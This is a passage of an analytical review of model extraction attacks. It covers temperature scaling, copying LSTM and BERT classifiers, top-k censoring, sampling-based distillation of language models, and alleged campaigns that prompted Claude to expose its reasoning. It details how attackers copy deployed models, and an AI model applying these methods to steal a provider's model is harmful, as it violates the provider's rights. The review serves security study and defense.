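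These results don't establish that size itself protects a victim. The ResNet-34 is larger and more accurate than the ResNet-18, but only the ResNet-18 matches the surrogate. Testing a ResNet-34 surrogate against both victims would help to separate the effects of size and matching. *DiMEx* can't separate these effects either, because its standard set-up pairs a ResNet-34 victim with a ResNet-18 surrogate to represent an attacker with limited computing resources.

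Juuti and colleagues' experiment included pairs in which the copy and the victim had the same architecture, which avoids the problem of mismatch. Among these pairs, transfer fell from 99.4% for the simplest victim to 15.5% for the deepest, although not at every step. This suggests that more complex victims are harder to attack through a copy, even when the attacker knows the architecture. It is weaker evidence about accuracy or agreement, which don't always move with transfer.

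The number of layers may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Robustness of DNN Models against Model Extraction Attacks* (2024), Hiramoto, Iwase and Maeda argue that researchers know too little about how a network's properties affect its resistance to extraction. They propose looking at how complicated the victim's input–output relationship is, how hard its task is, and how far the attacker's data differs from the victim's training data. Attackers have copied digit classifiers using random noise, which suggests that a large network trained on an easy task may compute something quite simple.

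### Why one temperature doesn't suit every architecture

Temperature divides the logits, so its effect depends on how large they are. This also complicates comparisons of temperature across architectures. Suppose two victims assign a photograph to the same class, and all but two classes have negligible probability. If the top two logits differ by 15 in one victim and by 1.5 in the other, the same temperature has very different effects on their output probabilities.

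| Margin | T | Margin divided by T | Top class | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000003 |
| 15 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| 15 | 40 | 0.375 | 0.593 | 0.407 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.593 | 0.407 |

At T = 4, the first victim still gives almost all the probability to one class, while the second spreads it nearly evenly. The first victim needs a temperature of 40 to produce equally soft probabilities. If one model's logits are c times another's, it needs c times the temperature to produce the same probabilities. A finding that "T = 4 works best" therefore partly reflects the size of the victim's logits.

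It is less clear how much logit sizes differ between architectures. *Caliber* states that a ResNet-50's margins on CIFAR-10 may be ten times those of MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, but it doesn't report either margin. Its other results suggest smaller differences. It measured how much random noise had to be added to the logits to lower each network's accuracy to a given level. Networks with larger margins should generally need more noise.

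Reducing accuracy to 50% on CIFAR-100 took noise with a standard deviation of 2.50 to 4.21 across 11 networks. MobileNetV2 needed 3.68, slightly more than a ResNet-56. On ImageNet, the range across eight networks was 2.18 to 4.32, with the ResNet-50 at the top and a newer MobileNet near the bottom. In both ranges, the largest value is at most about twice the smallest. Noise is only a rough guide to margins, because the networks started from different accuracies, and neither dataset is CIFAR-10. Still, a tenfold difference looks more like an extreme case than a typical one.

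Longer training also tends to widen the margins, because once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower its loss further by scaling up all its logits. Margins vary from image to image within one model, too. For Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-100 victim, the 90th-percentile margin was about 20 times the 10th-percentile one, a larger gap than the one suggested between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2.

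A difference in logit scale between victim and surrogate matters more at higher temperatures. Suppose the victim's margin is 15 and the surrogate's is 7.5, again with two classes. The surrogate already predicts the right class with near certainty, and at T = 1 the gradient on each logit is only about 0.0006. At T = 4, with the loss multiplied by T², the gradient is about 0.44, roughly 800 times larger. Training then pushes the surrogate to double its margin, which brings its probabilities closer to the victim's but doesn't change the predicted class.

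An attacker with unrounded probabilities can calculate the victim's margins and use them to adjust for its scale. Dividing the victim's median margin by a chosen constant gives a training temperature that softens a typical answer equally for any victim. In a Japanese technical report on ordinary distillation, Ishii, Nakano and colleagues set a separate temperature for each image, based on the larger model's scores. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 0.65% over a single temperature, so adjusting for scale may not help an attacker much.

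A very high temperature makes the adjustment largely unnecessary. At T = 100, which Zhu and colleagues used, the runner-up's probability is 0.463 with a margin of 15 and 0.496 with a margin of 1.5. Both probabilities are close to the high-temperature limit of 0.5, where the victim's scale hardly affects how much each class counts. However, temperatures this high can hurt a small surrogate.

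## Do these findings hold for recurrent networks?

The mathematics of temperature holds for any network that ends in softmax, because the gradient depends on the logits and not on how the network computed them. Only experiments can show whether a high training temperature produces better copies of recurrent networks. The one direct test is inconclusive because the attacker also had the true labels, and the published results don't separate their effect from that of temperature. The evidence on choosing queries and recovering weights is better.

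### Reading a sequence one step at a time

A recurrent network reads one element of a sequence at a time, such as a word or an hour of sensor readings. It keeps a running memory, called the hidden state, and at each step combines the new input with the previous state, using the same weights every time:

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

A final layer can turn any of these states into logits, so the network can produce an output after every step or only after the last. A toy network with one unit, hₜ = ReLU(xₜ + 0.5 hₜ₋₁), produces the states 1, 1.5 and 1.75 when given the sequence (1, 1, 1). Each input's influence halves at every later step, so by step 28 the first input has less than one hundred-millionth of its original influence. This kind of fading makes long sequences hard for simple recurrent networks to learn. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell, with learned gates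 that control how much of the cell to keep, overwrite and output. If a gate keeps 99% of the cell at each step, 76% of the first input's contribution remains at step 28.

An answer at step 21 depends only on the first 21 inputs. If a service returns an answer at every step, one 28-step query gives the attacker 28 answers. If it returns only the last answer but accepts sequences of any length, the attacker can get the same 28 answers by sending the first input, then the first two, and so on, but this takes 28 queries.

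### Copying an LSTM that reads digits

In *Model Extraction Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) asked whether an attacker could copy an LSTM with a simple recurrent network, which takes less computing power to train. Their 2019 Japanese conference paper describes the experiments in detail. The networks read each MNIST digit one row of pixels at a time, so each image became a sequence of 28 steps.

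Takemura and colleagues divided the 55,000 training images into five groups of 11,000. They trained the victim on four groups, and it classified 97.3% of the test images correctly. The attacker had the fifth group with its true labels and received the victim's logits at every step. They ran the attack five times, giving the attacker a different group each time, and averaged the results.

The attacker first compares the victim's top class at each step with the true label to find the steps where the victim's outputs reveal the most. Takemura and colleagues call these steps the "leaky time". The LSTM victim's accuracy began to rise at step 21 and was above 90% from step 26. With a simple recurrent network as the victim, accuracy began to rise at step 25 and was above 90% from step 27. They suggest that the LSTM leaks earlier because it retains more information.

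The attacker trains the surrogate on the true labels, then on the victim's logits from one leaky step, softened at a temperature of 1, 4 or 16. The best surrogate, which used step 27 and T = 16, reached 97.5%, slightly above the victim.

The leaky time may depend partly on how this victim was trained. MNIST digits occupy roughly the middle 20 rows of the image, so the last few rows are mostly blank. By step 25 the LSTM had usually processed the whole digit, yet its accuracy kept improving as it read blank rows. Training probably fitted its output layer mainly to the final state, so it misclassified earlier states even when they contained the answer. A network trained to classify correctly at every step would presumably leak much sooner. Takemura and colleagues expect some other kinds of sequence to leak near the beginning, which would make extraction easier.

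They also argue that an attacker couldn't have obtained the 97.5% surrogate from a victim that returned only its final answer. The text gives no accuracy for a surrogate trained on step 28, so it's unclear how much protection a provider would gain by withholding the earlier outputs. The gain may be very small for this victim, since steps 27 and 28 differ by one row of mostly blank pixels.

### How much of the gain came from temperature?

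The surrogate's lead of 0.2 percentage points amounts to 20 of the 10,000 test images. At an accuracy near 97%, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 0.16 points. The 97.5% is also the best result from up to 24 combinations of step and temperature scored on the same images, so it probably overstates the surrogate's accuracy somewhat. It would be safer to say that the surrogate matched the victim.

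Isolating the effect of temperature would require comparing surrogates trained on the same step at T = 1, 4 and 16, along with one trained only on the true labels. In both the 2019 paper and the first 2020 version, Takemura and colleagues show the results for the lower temperatures only as curves and do not give the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the labels alone.

The results at step 21 suggest that much of the surrogates' accuracy came from the true labels. Surrogates trained on the victim's outputs from that step reached about 95%, although the victim's own accuracy had only just begun to rise and would not pass 90% for another five steps. Soft labels can carry more information than their top class, as shown by the small network that learned to recognise threes without seeing any. Even so, it's hard to see how outputs this poor could have produced a 95% surrogate without the 11,000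 true labels. The much better outputs at step 27 added only about 2.5 points.

Takemura and colleagues expected a high temperature to help by making training converge faster, but this is doubtful because they trained for 220 passes through the data, which should have given even a slow surrogate time to catch up. The surrogate had already learned the right answers from the labels, so it could still learn mostly how the wrong digits compare from the victim. A higher temperature gives those digits more weight, which is a better reason to expect a benefit. Step size probably didn't distort the comparison between temperatures much, because the surrogate was trained with Adam, an optimiser closely related to AdamW.

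A single temperature may also suit some steps better than others. If the victim becomes more confident as it reads, its margins grow, and a temperature that moderately softens the output at step 27 could flatten the output at step 21 almost completely. Takemura and colleagues don't report margins, but an attacker with logits for every step could set a separate temperature for each.

Ordinary distillation offers some indirect support. *Recurrent Neural Network Training with Dark Knowledge Transfer* (2015) used a feedforward network's softened probabilities to train a recurrent one, which worked better than the other knowledge-transfer methods it tested. So soft labels can be useful to a recurrent surrogate even when the victim has a different structure. According to the paper, a very large T makes the targets uniform and therefore uninformative. Zhu and colleagues' surrogates trained at T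 = 100 suggest that this matters less when the probabilities are exact.

### A more capable surrogate

The simple recurrent surrogate reached 90.3% with 1,375 training images, and an LSTM surrogate did as well with about 500. Okada and Hasegawa saw a similar reduction with convolutional surrogates. In the recurrent experiment, the attacker had true labels for every image, so the LSTM might have needed fewer images even without a victim model to copy.

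Takemura and colleagues also report an LSTM surrogate with 99.69% accuracy, which is difficult to believe. At that accuracy, it would have made 31 errors on the test set. The victim, also an LSTM, made 270 despite having four times as many training images, and Hinton and colleagues' large feedforward network made 67. Training on the outputs of a victim that is 97.3% accurate is unlikely to produce such an improvement.

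The two versions give different amounts of training data for this surrogate. The 2019 paper gives 110,000 images, twice the size of the whole training set, while the first 2020 version gives 11,000. The larger number is probably a mistake. The 99.69% accuracy could also be a misprint, or it could have been measured on images the surrogate had trained on. According to the journal version's abstract, attackers can obtain a more accurate model, especially by choosing a more complex architecture than the victim's. If that claim depends on the 99.69% figure, it is weakly supported.

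### Forecasts have no temperature

Many recurrent networks predict quantities instead of classes, a task known as regression. A network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature returns its final numbers directly, without softmax, so the attacker has no probabilities to soften. The provider can't apply a served temperature either, because dividing a forecast of 20°C by four would make it wrong.

The absence of softmax doesn't protect simple regression models. A linear regression returns w·x + b directly, so the equation-solving attack on logistic regression works without the log-odds step. Adding noise to the answers makes the attack harder, but not impossible. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) describes an attack that uses large numbers of queries against regression models protected by differential privacy,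 a technique that hides information behind random noise. If the service adds fresh noise to every answer, averaging 100 answers to the same query reduces the noise to a tenth of its original size.

Takemura and colleagues tested recurrent networks on hourly air-quality data. The victim was an LSTM that took 72 hours of six measurements as input, including temperature, humidity and the response of a carbon monoxide sensor, and predicted all six for the next hour. They trained it on data from 2004 and tested it on data from 2005. The attacker had one, three or six months of the 2004 data, so its data overlapped with the victim's training set, unlike in the digit experiment.

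The obvious approach is to penalise the squared difference between the two models' forecasts. If the victim's forecast is rₜ and the surrogate's is rₛ, this copying loss is

½(rₛ − rₜ)²

Takemura and colleagues also tried a *teacher-bounded* loss, borrowed from research on distilling object detectors. It uses the true value y:

(rₛ − y)² if (rₛ − y)² + m > (rₜ − y)², and 0 otherwise

The surrogate keeps learning from an example until its squared error is smaller than the victim's by at least m. For example, if the true temperature is 20°C and the victim forecasts 22°C, the victim's squared error is 4, so the surrogate keeps learning from that example until its own squared error is at most 4 − m.

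| Surrogate's forecast | Copying loss | Bounded loss, m = 1 | Bounded loss, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23°C | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 22°C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 21°C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 20°C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The copying loss penalises the surrogate for being right when the victim is wrong, so it trains for fidelity. The bounded loss always pushes the surrogate towards the true value, and the victim's forecast only determines when the pushing stops. When m is larger than the victim's squared error, as in the last column, the loss no longer depends on the victim, and the surrogate learns only from the true data.

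Surrogates trained with the copying loss did worse than surrogates trained on the attacker's data without any queries, while those trained with the bounded loss did better. The best version, which used unsquared distances, reached 85.9% with one month of data, 87.8% with three and 88.3% with six, still well below the victim's 94.5%.

Takemura and colleagues think the copying loss failed because its values could become very large and training hadn't converged. They expect every loss to reach the same accuracy given enough data and training. If so, querying the victim speeds up the attacker's training but doesn't improve the final model.

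It is also uncertain how much the victim contributes to the bounded loss's success. The surrogates trained without queries minimised the mean absolute error, so they differed from the others in both the form of the loss and the use of the victim. A fairer control would use the bounded formula without the stopping condition. The closest experiment to this varied m, since a larger m reduces the victim's influence. Accuracy fell at m = 100, and Takemura and colleagues suspected overfitting at m = 500. This suggests that the stopping condition helps, perhaps by preventing the surrogate from overfitting its small dataset.

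The 2019 paper doesn't define accuracy for a forecast. The first 2020 version of Takemura and colleagues' paper uses R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the average. A high R² can be easy to get on hourly temperature data, because the temperature rarely changes much in an hour, so a forecaster that repeats the last reading can score well. That forecaster would be a useful baseline for both the victim and the surrogate.

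Attackers also have less economic reason to extract a forecasting model. Getting the correct label for an X-ray requires a specialist, but an attacker can get the correct value for a one-hour forecast by waiting an hour. Shafran and colleagues' argument that attackers could often get their labels elsewhere is especially strong for forecasting.

### Real sequences

Image rows are a poor substitute for speech or text. Every MNIST sequence has the same length and ends in nearly blank rows, and even a simple recurrent network can classify the digits well. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used real text, with classifiers that were either convolutional networks or gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU returned an answer only after the last word, so the attacker had no intermediate outputs to use.

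The attacker sent Wikipedia passages unrelated to the victims' tasks and received only hard labels. Two of the tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the third was to sort news articles into four topics. In these runs, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. The table shows how often the two agreed on test data.

| Victim's task | 10,000 selected passages | 30,000 selected passages | All 89,000 passages | 100,000 random word sequences |
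|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 77.1% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 75.8% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 77.7% | 82.9% | 86.4% | 53.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 75.9% | 86.0% | 90.1% | 35.5% |

The attacker selected passages using a method that favours those on which the surrogate's predictions differ most from its predictions on earlier queries. At 30,000 queries, this raised agreement by 1.6 to 3.7 points over random selection.

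As with image classifiers, unrelated but natural inputs work quite well, while the success of random ones varies greatly with the task. For the classifier of short reviews, a copy trained on random words did almost as well as one trained on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, perhaps because single words such as "awful" reveal much of the sentiment. For long reviews, the copy trained on random words was barely better than guessing. The table doesn't separate recurrent from convolutional victims, so it is stronger evidence that the pattern extends to text than that it extends to recurrent networks. Pal and colleagues do report that extraction also works when one model is recurrent and the other convolutional.

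These hard-label attacks did not depend on temperature. Pal and colleagues compared hard labels with full probabilities on image classifiers, using 10,000 queries. Probabilities raised agreement from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.7% to 86.9% on traffic signs. The attacker queried with unrelated photographs, on which a victim is likely to be less confident. A GRU given unrelated text might reveal just as much, but the comparison did not include recurrent networks.

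Few other researchers have studied recurrent victim models. Oliynyk and colleagues list a GRU attack that reached 89.1% to 93.0% fidelity with 89,000 queries, alongside the work of Takemura and colleagues. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), attacks on text models have since moved from simple recurrent classifiers to BERT, a transformer, and then to large language models. Zhao and colleagues have separate categories for attacks on text, vision and graph models, but none for time series. Recurrent networks are still used for signal processing and on devices with little computing power, so attackers may have reason to copy them.

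### Recovering recurrent weights

In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first cryptanalytic extraction attack on recurrent networks with ReLU units. It works with either raw outputs or hard labels.

A recurrent network that reads 1,000 inputs applies its recurrent layer 1,000 times, much like a feedforward network 1,000 layers deep, so a long sequence could make extraction very difficult. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling the inputs so that the victim behaves like a much shallower feedforward network. The depth of that network depends on how many recurrent layers the victim has, not on the length of the sequence.

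Reusing weights causes another difficulty because it makes the scale of a hidden unit matter, which it doesn't in a feedforward copy. Suppose an attacker treats the first two steps of the toy network above as separate layers. A copy that doubles the first state and halves the recurrent weight, from 0.5 to 0.25, gives exactly the right answer at step 2. But a recurrent copy has to use the same unit at the same scale at every step. If the attacker uses the 0.25 in such a copy and leaves the input weight at 1, the sequence (1, 1, 1) produces 1, 1.25 and 1.31 instead of 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

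Wei and colleagues therefore added a procedure that keeps the scale and order of the hidden units consistent from one step to the next. Networks with several recurrent layers needed further methods, because their equivalent feedforward networks contain branches that interfere with the usual way of finding signs. Wei and colleagues extracted networks of five architectures with up to three recurrent layers, both from raw outputs and from hard labels. Using raw outputs, they also tested longer sequences, going from 20 steps to 1,024 without changing the victim's weights.

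Changing the served temperature would not stop the hard-label version. However, these attacks depend on the abrupt changes in slope that ReLU units produce, and the gates of a standard LSTM use smooth functions, so the method doesn't transfer directly to victim models like the one Takemura and colleagues copied.

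## Do they hold for transformers and language models?

The findings on labels and architectures hold fairly well for transformers that classify text, because the output is still a short list of class probabilities. Language models that write text differ because they generate each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and a service may return probabilities for only a few of those tokens or for none. Even so, the text alone can be enough to copy much of what a model can do.

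A transformer is a neural network that processes all the words of a passage together, using a mechanism called attention to let each word's representation depend on the others. Most current language models are transformers.

### Copying classifiers built on BERT

BERT is a transformer that Google trained on a large body of text and released publicly. To build a classifier, a company adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the network, training it a little further on the company's own examples. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied such classifiers. Their attacker also started from the public BERT and sent the victim's classifier text based on Wikipedia, unrelated to the victim's training data.

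| Task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate trained on probabilities | Surrogate trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 67,349 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences, 3 classes | 392,702 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions, 2 classes | 9,427 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 66.0% |

Without the probabilities, the attacker lost less than one percentage point on each task. This is unsurprising with two classes, because the probabilities add only one number to the label. The victim models also seem to have been very confident. Three of the four example probabilities that Krishna and colleagues print are above 98%, even though the inputs were garbled. Ullah and Khojasteh's image classifiers were also very confident, and soft labels helped little there too.

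Training on random sequences of words worked almost as well as training on Wikipedia text for the first two tasks, reaching accuracies of 90.1% and 76.3%. It failed altogether on the yes-or-no questions.

### Larger and pretrained surrogates

BERT comes in two sizes, BERT-base with 12 layers and BERT-large with 24. Krishna and colleagues tried all four pairings of victim and surrogate, and so did He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* He, Lyu and colleagues also used each surrogate to make adversarial examples, which were sentences with deliberate typing errors, and counted how many fooled the victim.

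| Victim | Surrogate | Accuracy on sentence relations (Krishna and colleagues) | Accuracy on news topics (He and colleagues) | Adversarial examples that fooled the victim (He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 89.9% | 42.7% |

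The larger surrogate was more accurate whichever victim it copied, but matching the surrogate to the victim mattered more for adversarial examples. When the victim was BERT-base, examples made with a BERT-base surrogate fooled it more often than those made with a BERT-large surrogate, even though the BERT-base surrogate was slightly less accurate. Juuti and colleagues found the same difference between accuracy and adversarial transfer in small image classifiers.

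These pairings also separate the effect of the victim's size from the effect of its mismatch with the surrogate, which the ResNet comparisons couldn't do. A BERT-base surrogate did worse against the larger victim than against the smaller one, but a BERT-large surrogate did better. The larger victim was therefore harder to copy only when the surrogate was smaller than it.

A surrogate from another model family can outperform one with the victim's architecture. Krishna and colleagues used XLNet, a newer pretrained transformer, to copy a BERT-large victim on a task that requires finding the answer to a question in a passage. XLNet scored 89.2 and a BERT-large surrogate scored 86.1 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. XLNet also scored 2.2 points higher when both models were trained on the real dataset, so most of its lead probably came from being a better model in general.

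Pretraining made a much larger difference. Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a question-answering network without BERT's kind of pretraining, on the same victim's answers. It scored 79.5 when the training inputs were real questions and 58.9 when they were the artificial Wikipedia ones, whereas BERT-large lost only 4.5 points from the same change. QANet also differs from BERT in architecture, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of pretraining, but it is closer to a direct test than the image experiments. A surrogate that already represents language well can apparently learn a task from strange examples because it doesn't also have to learn the language from them.

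### A softmax over a whole vocabulary

A generative language model computes a new softmax for every token it outputs, so a 500-token answer involves 500 distributions. Some services return the log probabilities of the top k tokens at each step, and others return only the text.

The effect of a given temperature depends on the size of the vocabulary. Suppose one token has a logit of 20 and every other token has a logit of 0. The table compares the top token's probability with 10 classes and with 100,000.

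| T | 10 classes | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 0.9996 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.0015 |

A temperature that barely softens an image classifier's output can give thousands of irrelevant tokens in a language model more combined probability than the best token. The effect is usually less abrupt in practice because the irrelevant tokens' logits vary. It may still partly explain why *Distillation Scaling Laws* found that a training temperature of 1 worked best.

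Other recent papers on distilling language models differ on the best training temperature. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) used only the larger model's top 256 tokens, which limits the flooding in the table, and found that intermediate temperatures worked best for mathematics. On a programming test, temperature hardly mattered once the smaller model had 64 attempts at each problem. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried five temperatures for the larger model's probabilities and adopted 0.75, but cautioned that single training runs could not establish the best value. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) gave a few examples in which a small model followed instructions better after training at a temperature other than 1, but these are weak evidence. None of these results suggests that the temperature of 100 used by Zhu and colleagues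 would help with a language model.

### What repeated samples reveal

An attacker who sees only text gets one draw from each distribution. Repeating the prompt gives another draw of the first token, and over many repetitions each token's share of the draws approaches its probability. The sampling temperature affects how much the attacker learns from a given number of draws.

Take the earlier example in which the next word can only be "car", "truck" or "carrot", with logits of 8, 4 and 0, and suppose the attacker collects 1,000 draws. If two words appear nᵢ and nⱼ times, the attacker can estimate the difference between their logits as T × ln(nᵢ/nⱼ), with a standard error of about

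T × √(1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ)

| Sampling temperature | Expected counts | Error in car minus truck (true value 4) | Error in car minus carrot (true value 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1,000, 0, 0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 1 | 982, 18, 0.3 | 0.24 | Usually unknown |
| 2 | 867, 117, 16 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 665, 245, 90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 419, 326, 254 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

At T = 1, there is a 72% chance that "carrot" never appears. A moderate temperature makes it more likely to appear, but a very high one makes the counts so similar that chance variation hides the differences. Rounded probabilities showed the same trade-off. With a full vocabulary, the useful temperature range is narrower because irrelevant tokens soon take up most of the draws as the temperature rises.

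A service that returns log-probabilities gives the attacker the same information as repeated sampling, but in one query and without sampling error. Repeated sampling also becomes less efficient after the first token, because the sampled texts diverge and the attacker seldom sees the same context twice.

### Training on sampled text

The attacker can avoid estimating probabilities altogether by training the surrogate to predict the sampled text. For each sampled token, the loss is −ln q, where q is the surrogate's probability for that token. If the victim draws token i with probability pᵢ, the average loss is

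−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

When a copy is trained on tokens sampled from the victim's output distribution, its expected loss is the cross-entropy with the victim's soft label. Sampled text is therefore a noisy substitute for soft labels. It is correct on average, but each sample gives only one token instead of the full distribution.

Text sampled at T = 2 follows the probabilities at that temperature, so a surrogate trained on it learns the flatter distribution unless it also uses T = 2 during training. A high sampling temperature does further damage because each unlikely token becomes part of the context for later tokens, so one bad draw can spoil the rest of an answer.

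We therefore expect an intermediate sampling temperature to produce the best training text. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that the smaller model's performance does rise and then fall as the larger model's sampling temperature increases.

*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) compared sampling at a low temperature with sampling at T = 1. It trained a four-billion-parameter model on 50,000 mathematics answers from the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The answers sampled at T = 1 were more varied and harder to learn from, but they produced a better model. This is compatible with the rise and fall, since T = 1 is not especially high for a language model.

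Variety also depends on the samples being independent. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a provider link the random draws behind similar queries from different accounts. Each account still receives ordinary, independent samples, but an attacker who pools many accounts gets related ones. In the simplest version, 100 accounts that each draw 1,000 samples all receive the same 1,000. The theoretical limit on the gap between the surrogate's training error and its true error is then about ten times larger than with 100,000 independent samples. In experiments with the full method, surrogates did worse at mathematics and programming, although the victim's distribution hadn't changed.

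### How much top-k output hides

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much remains unknown when a service returns scores for only k tokens. They measured this as the largest total variation distance between any two distributions that fit the returned scores. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

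Suppose first that the service returns relative scores, meaning logits from which the attacker can't calculate the actual probabilities. Let V be the size of the vocabulary, τ the lowest returned logit and Z the sum of the exponentials of the returned logits. No hidden token can have a logit above τ, so the hidden tokens add at most (V − k) exp(τ) to the softmax denominator. Their largest possible share of the probability is

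Uₖ = (V − k) exp(τ) / (Z + (V − k) exp(τ))

Nie and colleagues prove that Uₖ is also the largest possible distance between two distributions that fit the answer.

For the car photograph, a top-2 answer with logits of 8 and 4 gives Z = 3,036. If "carrot" is the only hidden class, it can add at most 55 to Z, so Uₖ is 0.018. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 99,998 hidden ones could add almost 5.5 million, and Uₖ rises to 0.9994. But if the service returns normalised probabilities of 0.98169 and 0.01798, the attacker knows that the hidden tokens have a total probability of 0.00033, however many there are. With a large vocabulary, this hidden probability measures the ambiguity of normalised output.

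Nie and colleagues measured Uₖ at 3,200 positions in text, using a version of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

| k | Average Uₖ with relative scores |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.908 |
| 50 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 0.809 |

At k = 20, the average ambiguity falls from 0.908 to 0.176 if the service returns normalised log-probabilities. Many services do, so 0.176 is more relevant to them. The 0.908 figure also describes a worst case, in which every hidden token might be as likely as the twentieth.

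An attacker who knows which public model the victim started from can narrow the possibilities further. If the attacker assumes fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than 1, the figure for relative scores falls from 0.908 to 0.492. But the attacker can't check this assumption for the hidden tokens, and Nie and colleagues found that heavy fine-tuning violated it.

### Why matching probabilities doesn't guarantee a skill

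Knowing more of the distribution doesn't necessarily produce a more capable copy. Nie and colleagues created the victim by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. Each surrogate started from the original Qwen3-0.6B, and the last column gives its improvement as a share of the victim's.

| What the attacker received | Text used for training | GSM8K accuracy | Skill recovered |
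|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wikipedia | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-k scores | Wikipedia | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-k scores | GSM8K questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits | GSM8K questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Generated answers | GSM8K | 43.0% | 96.1% |

Training on top-k scores for GSM8K questions recovered 11.8% of the skill, a very small gain over the 8.4% recovered by training on Wikipedia without a victim model. Training on generated text recovered far more and needed only 2,000 answers.

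On Wikipedia, the surrogate with full logits removed 97% of the KL divergence that remained after training without a victim, but it recovered only 15.3% of the skill. The surrogate with top-k scores had a higher KL divergence than the one trained without a victim, yet it recovered more than three times as much skill as the surrogate with full logits.

Where the attacker saw the victim's probabilities explains much of this result. The logits on GSM8K came from positions in the questions, so they showed how the victim would continue a half-finished question but not the steps of a solution, which the generated answers included. The experiment therefore doesn't show that text is inherently more useful than probabilities. An attacker who received logits at each step of an answer could follow the solution too, and Nie and colleagues treat this access as equivalent to generation. When they combined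 generated answers with logits, the surrogate recovered 102.6% of the skill, which is within the normal variation of full recovery.

KL divergence is also an average over many positions, and here the researchers measured it on Wikipedia text, where arithmetic rarely matters. A surrogate can match the victim almost everywhere and still differ at the few tokens that determine the result of a calculation. If a solution has 50 tokens that must all be right, a surrogate that gets each one right 99% of the time gets 61% of solutions right, and at 95% per token this falls to 8%.

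In the mathematics test, each model wrote its most likely token at every step, so the probabilities of the other tokens did not affect the score. This may be why the top-k surrogate did comparatively well on Wikipedia. In a related run, the same method matched the victim's top token 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a method with a much lower KL divergence.

The gap between top-k scores and full logits also depends on the task. When the victim was fine-tuned to write short programs, extraction recovered 46.3% of the skill from top-k scores, 44.4% from full logits, and all of it from generated programs. Nie and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning depends more on seeing the intermediate steps.

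All these surrogates started from the same model as their victim, which is an unusual advantage. When the victim was a larger Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, top-k scores no longer helped the surrogate match its distribution, though full logits still did. Nie and colleagues did not measure skill in that experiment, so the 96% figure may not apply to a much larger commercial victim.

### What the reported campaigns collected

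The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 relied on generated text, and its description doesn't mention logits or token probabilities. Of the more than 16 million exchanges, the company attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says all three targeted reasoning, programming and software tool use. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

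According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A laboratory could use such grades to reward its own model for good answers instead of training it to imitate Claude's. The surrogate can then learn from text that the victim never wrote, and neither the training temperature nor the victim's token probabilities need be involved.

These are still one company's allegations, and Fortune (2026) presented them as such. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the accused laboratories' models improved. But the alleged focus on reasoning and worked solutions fits the GSM8K result, where seeing whole answers mattered most.

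### Recovering the final layer

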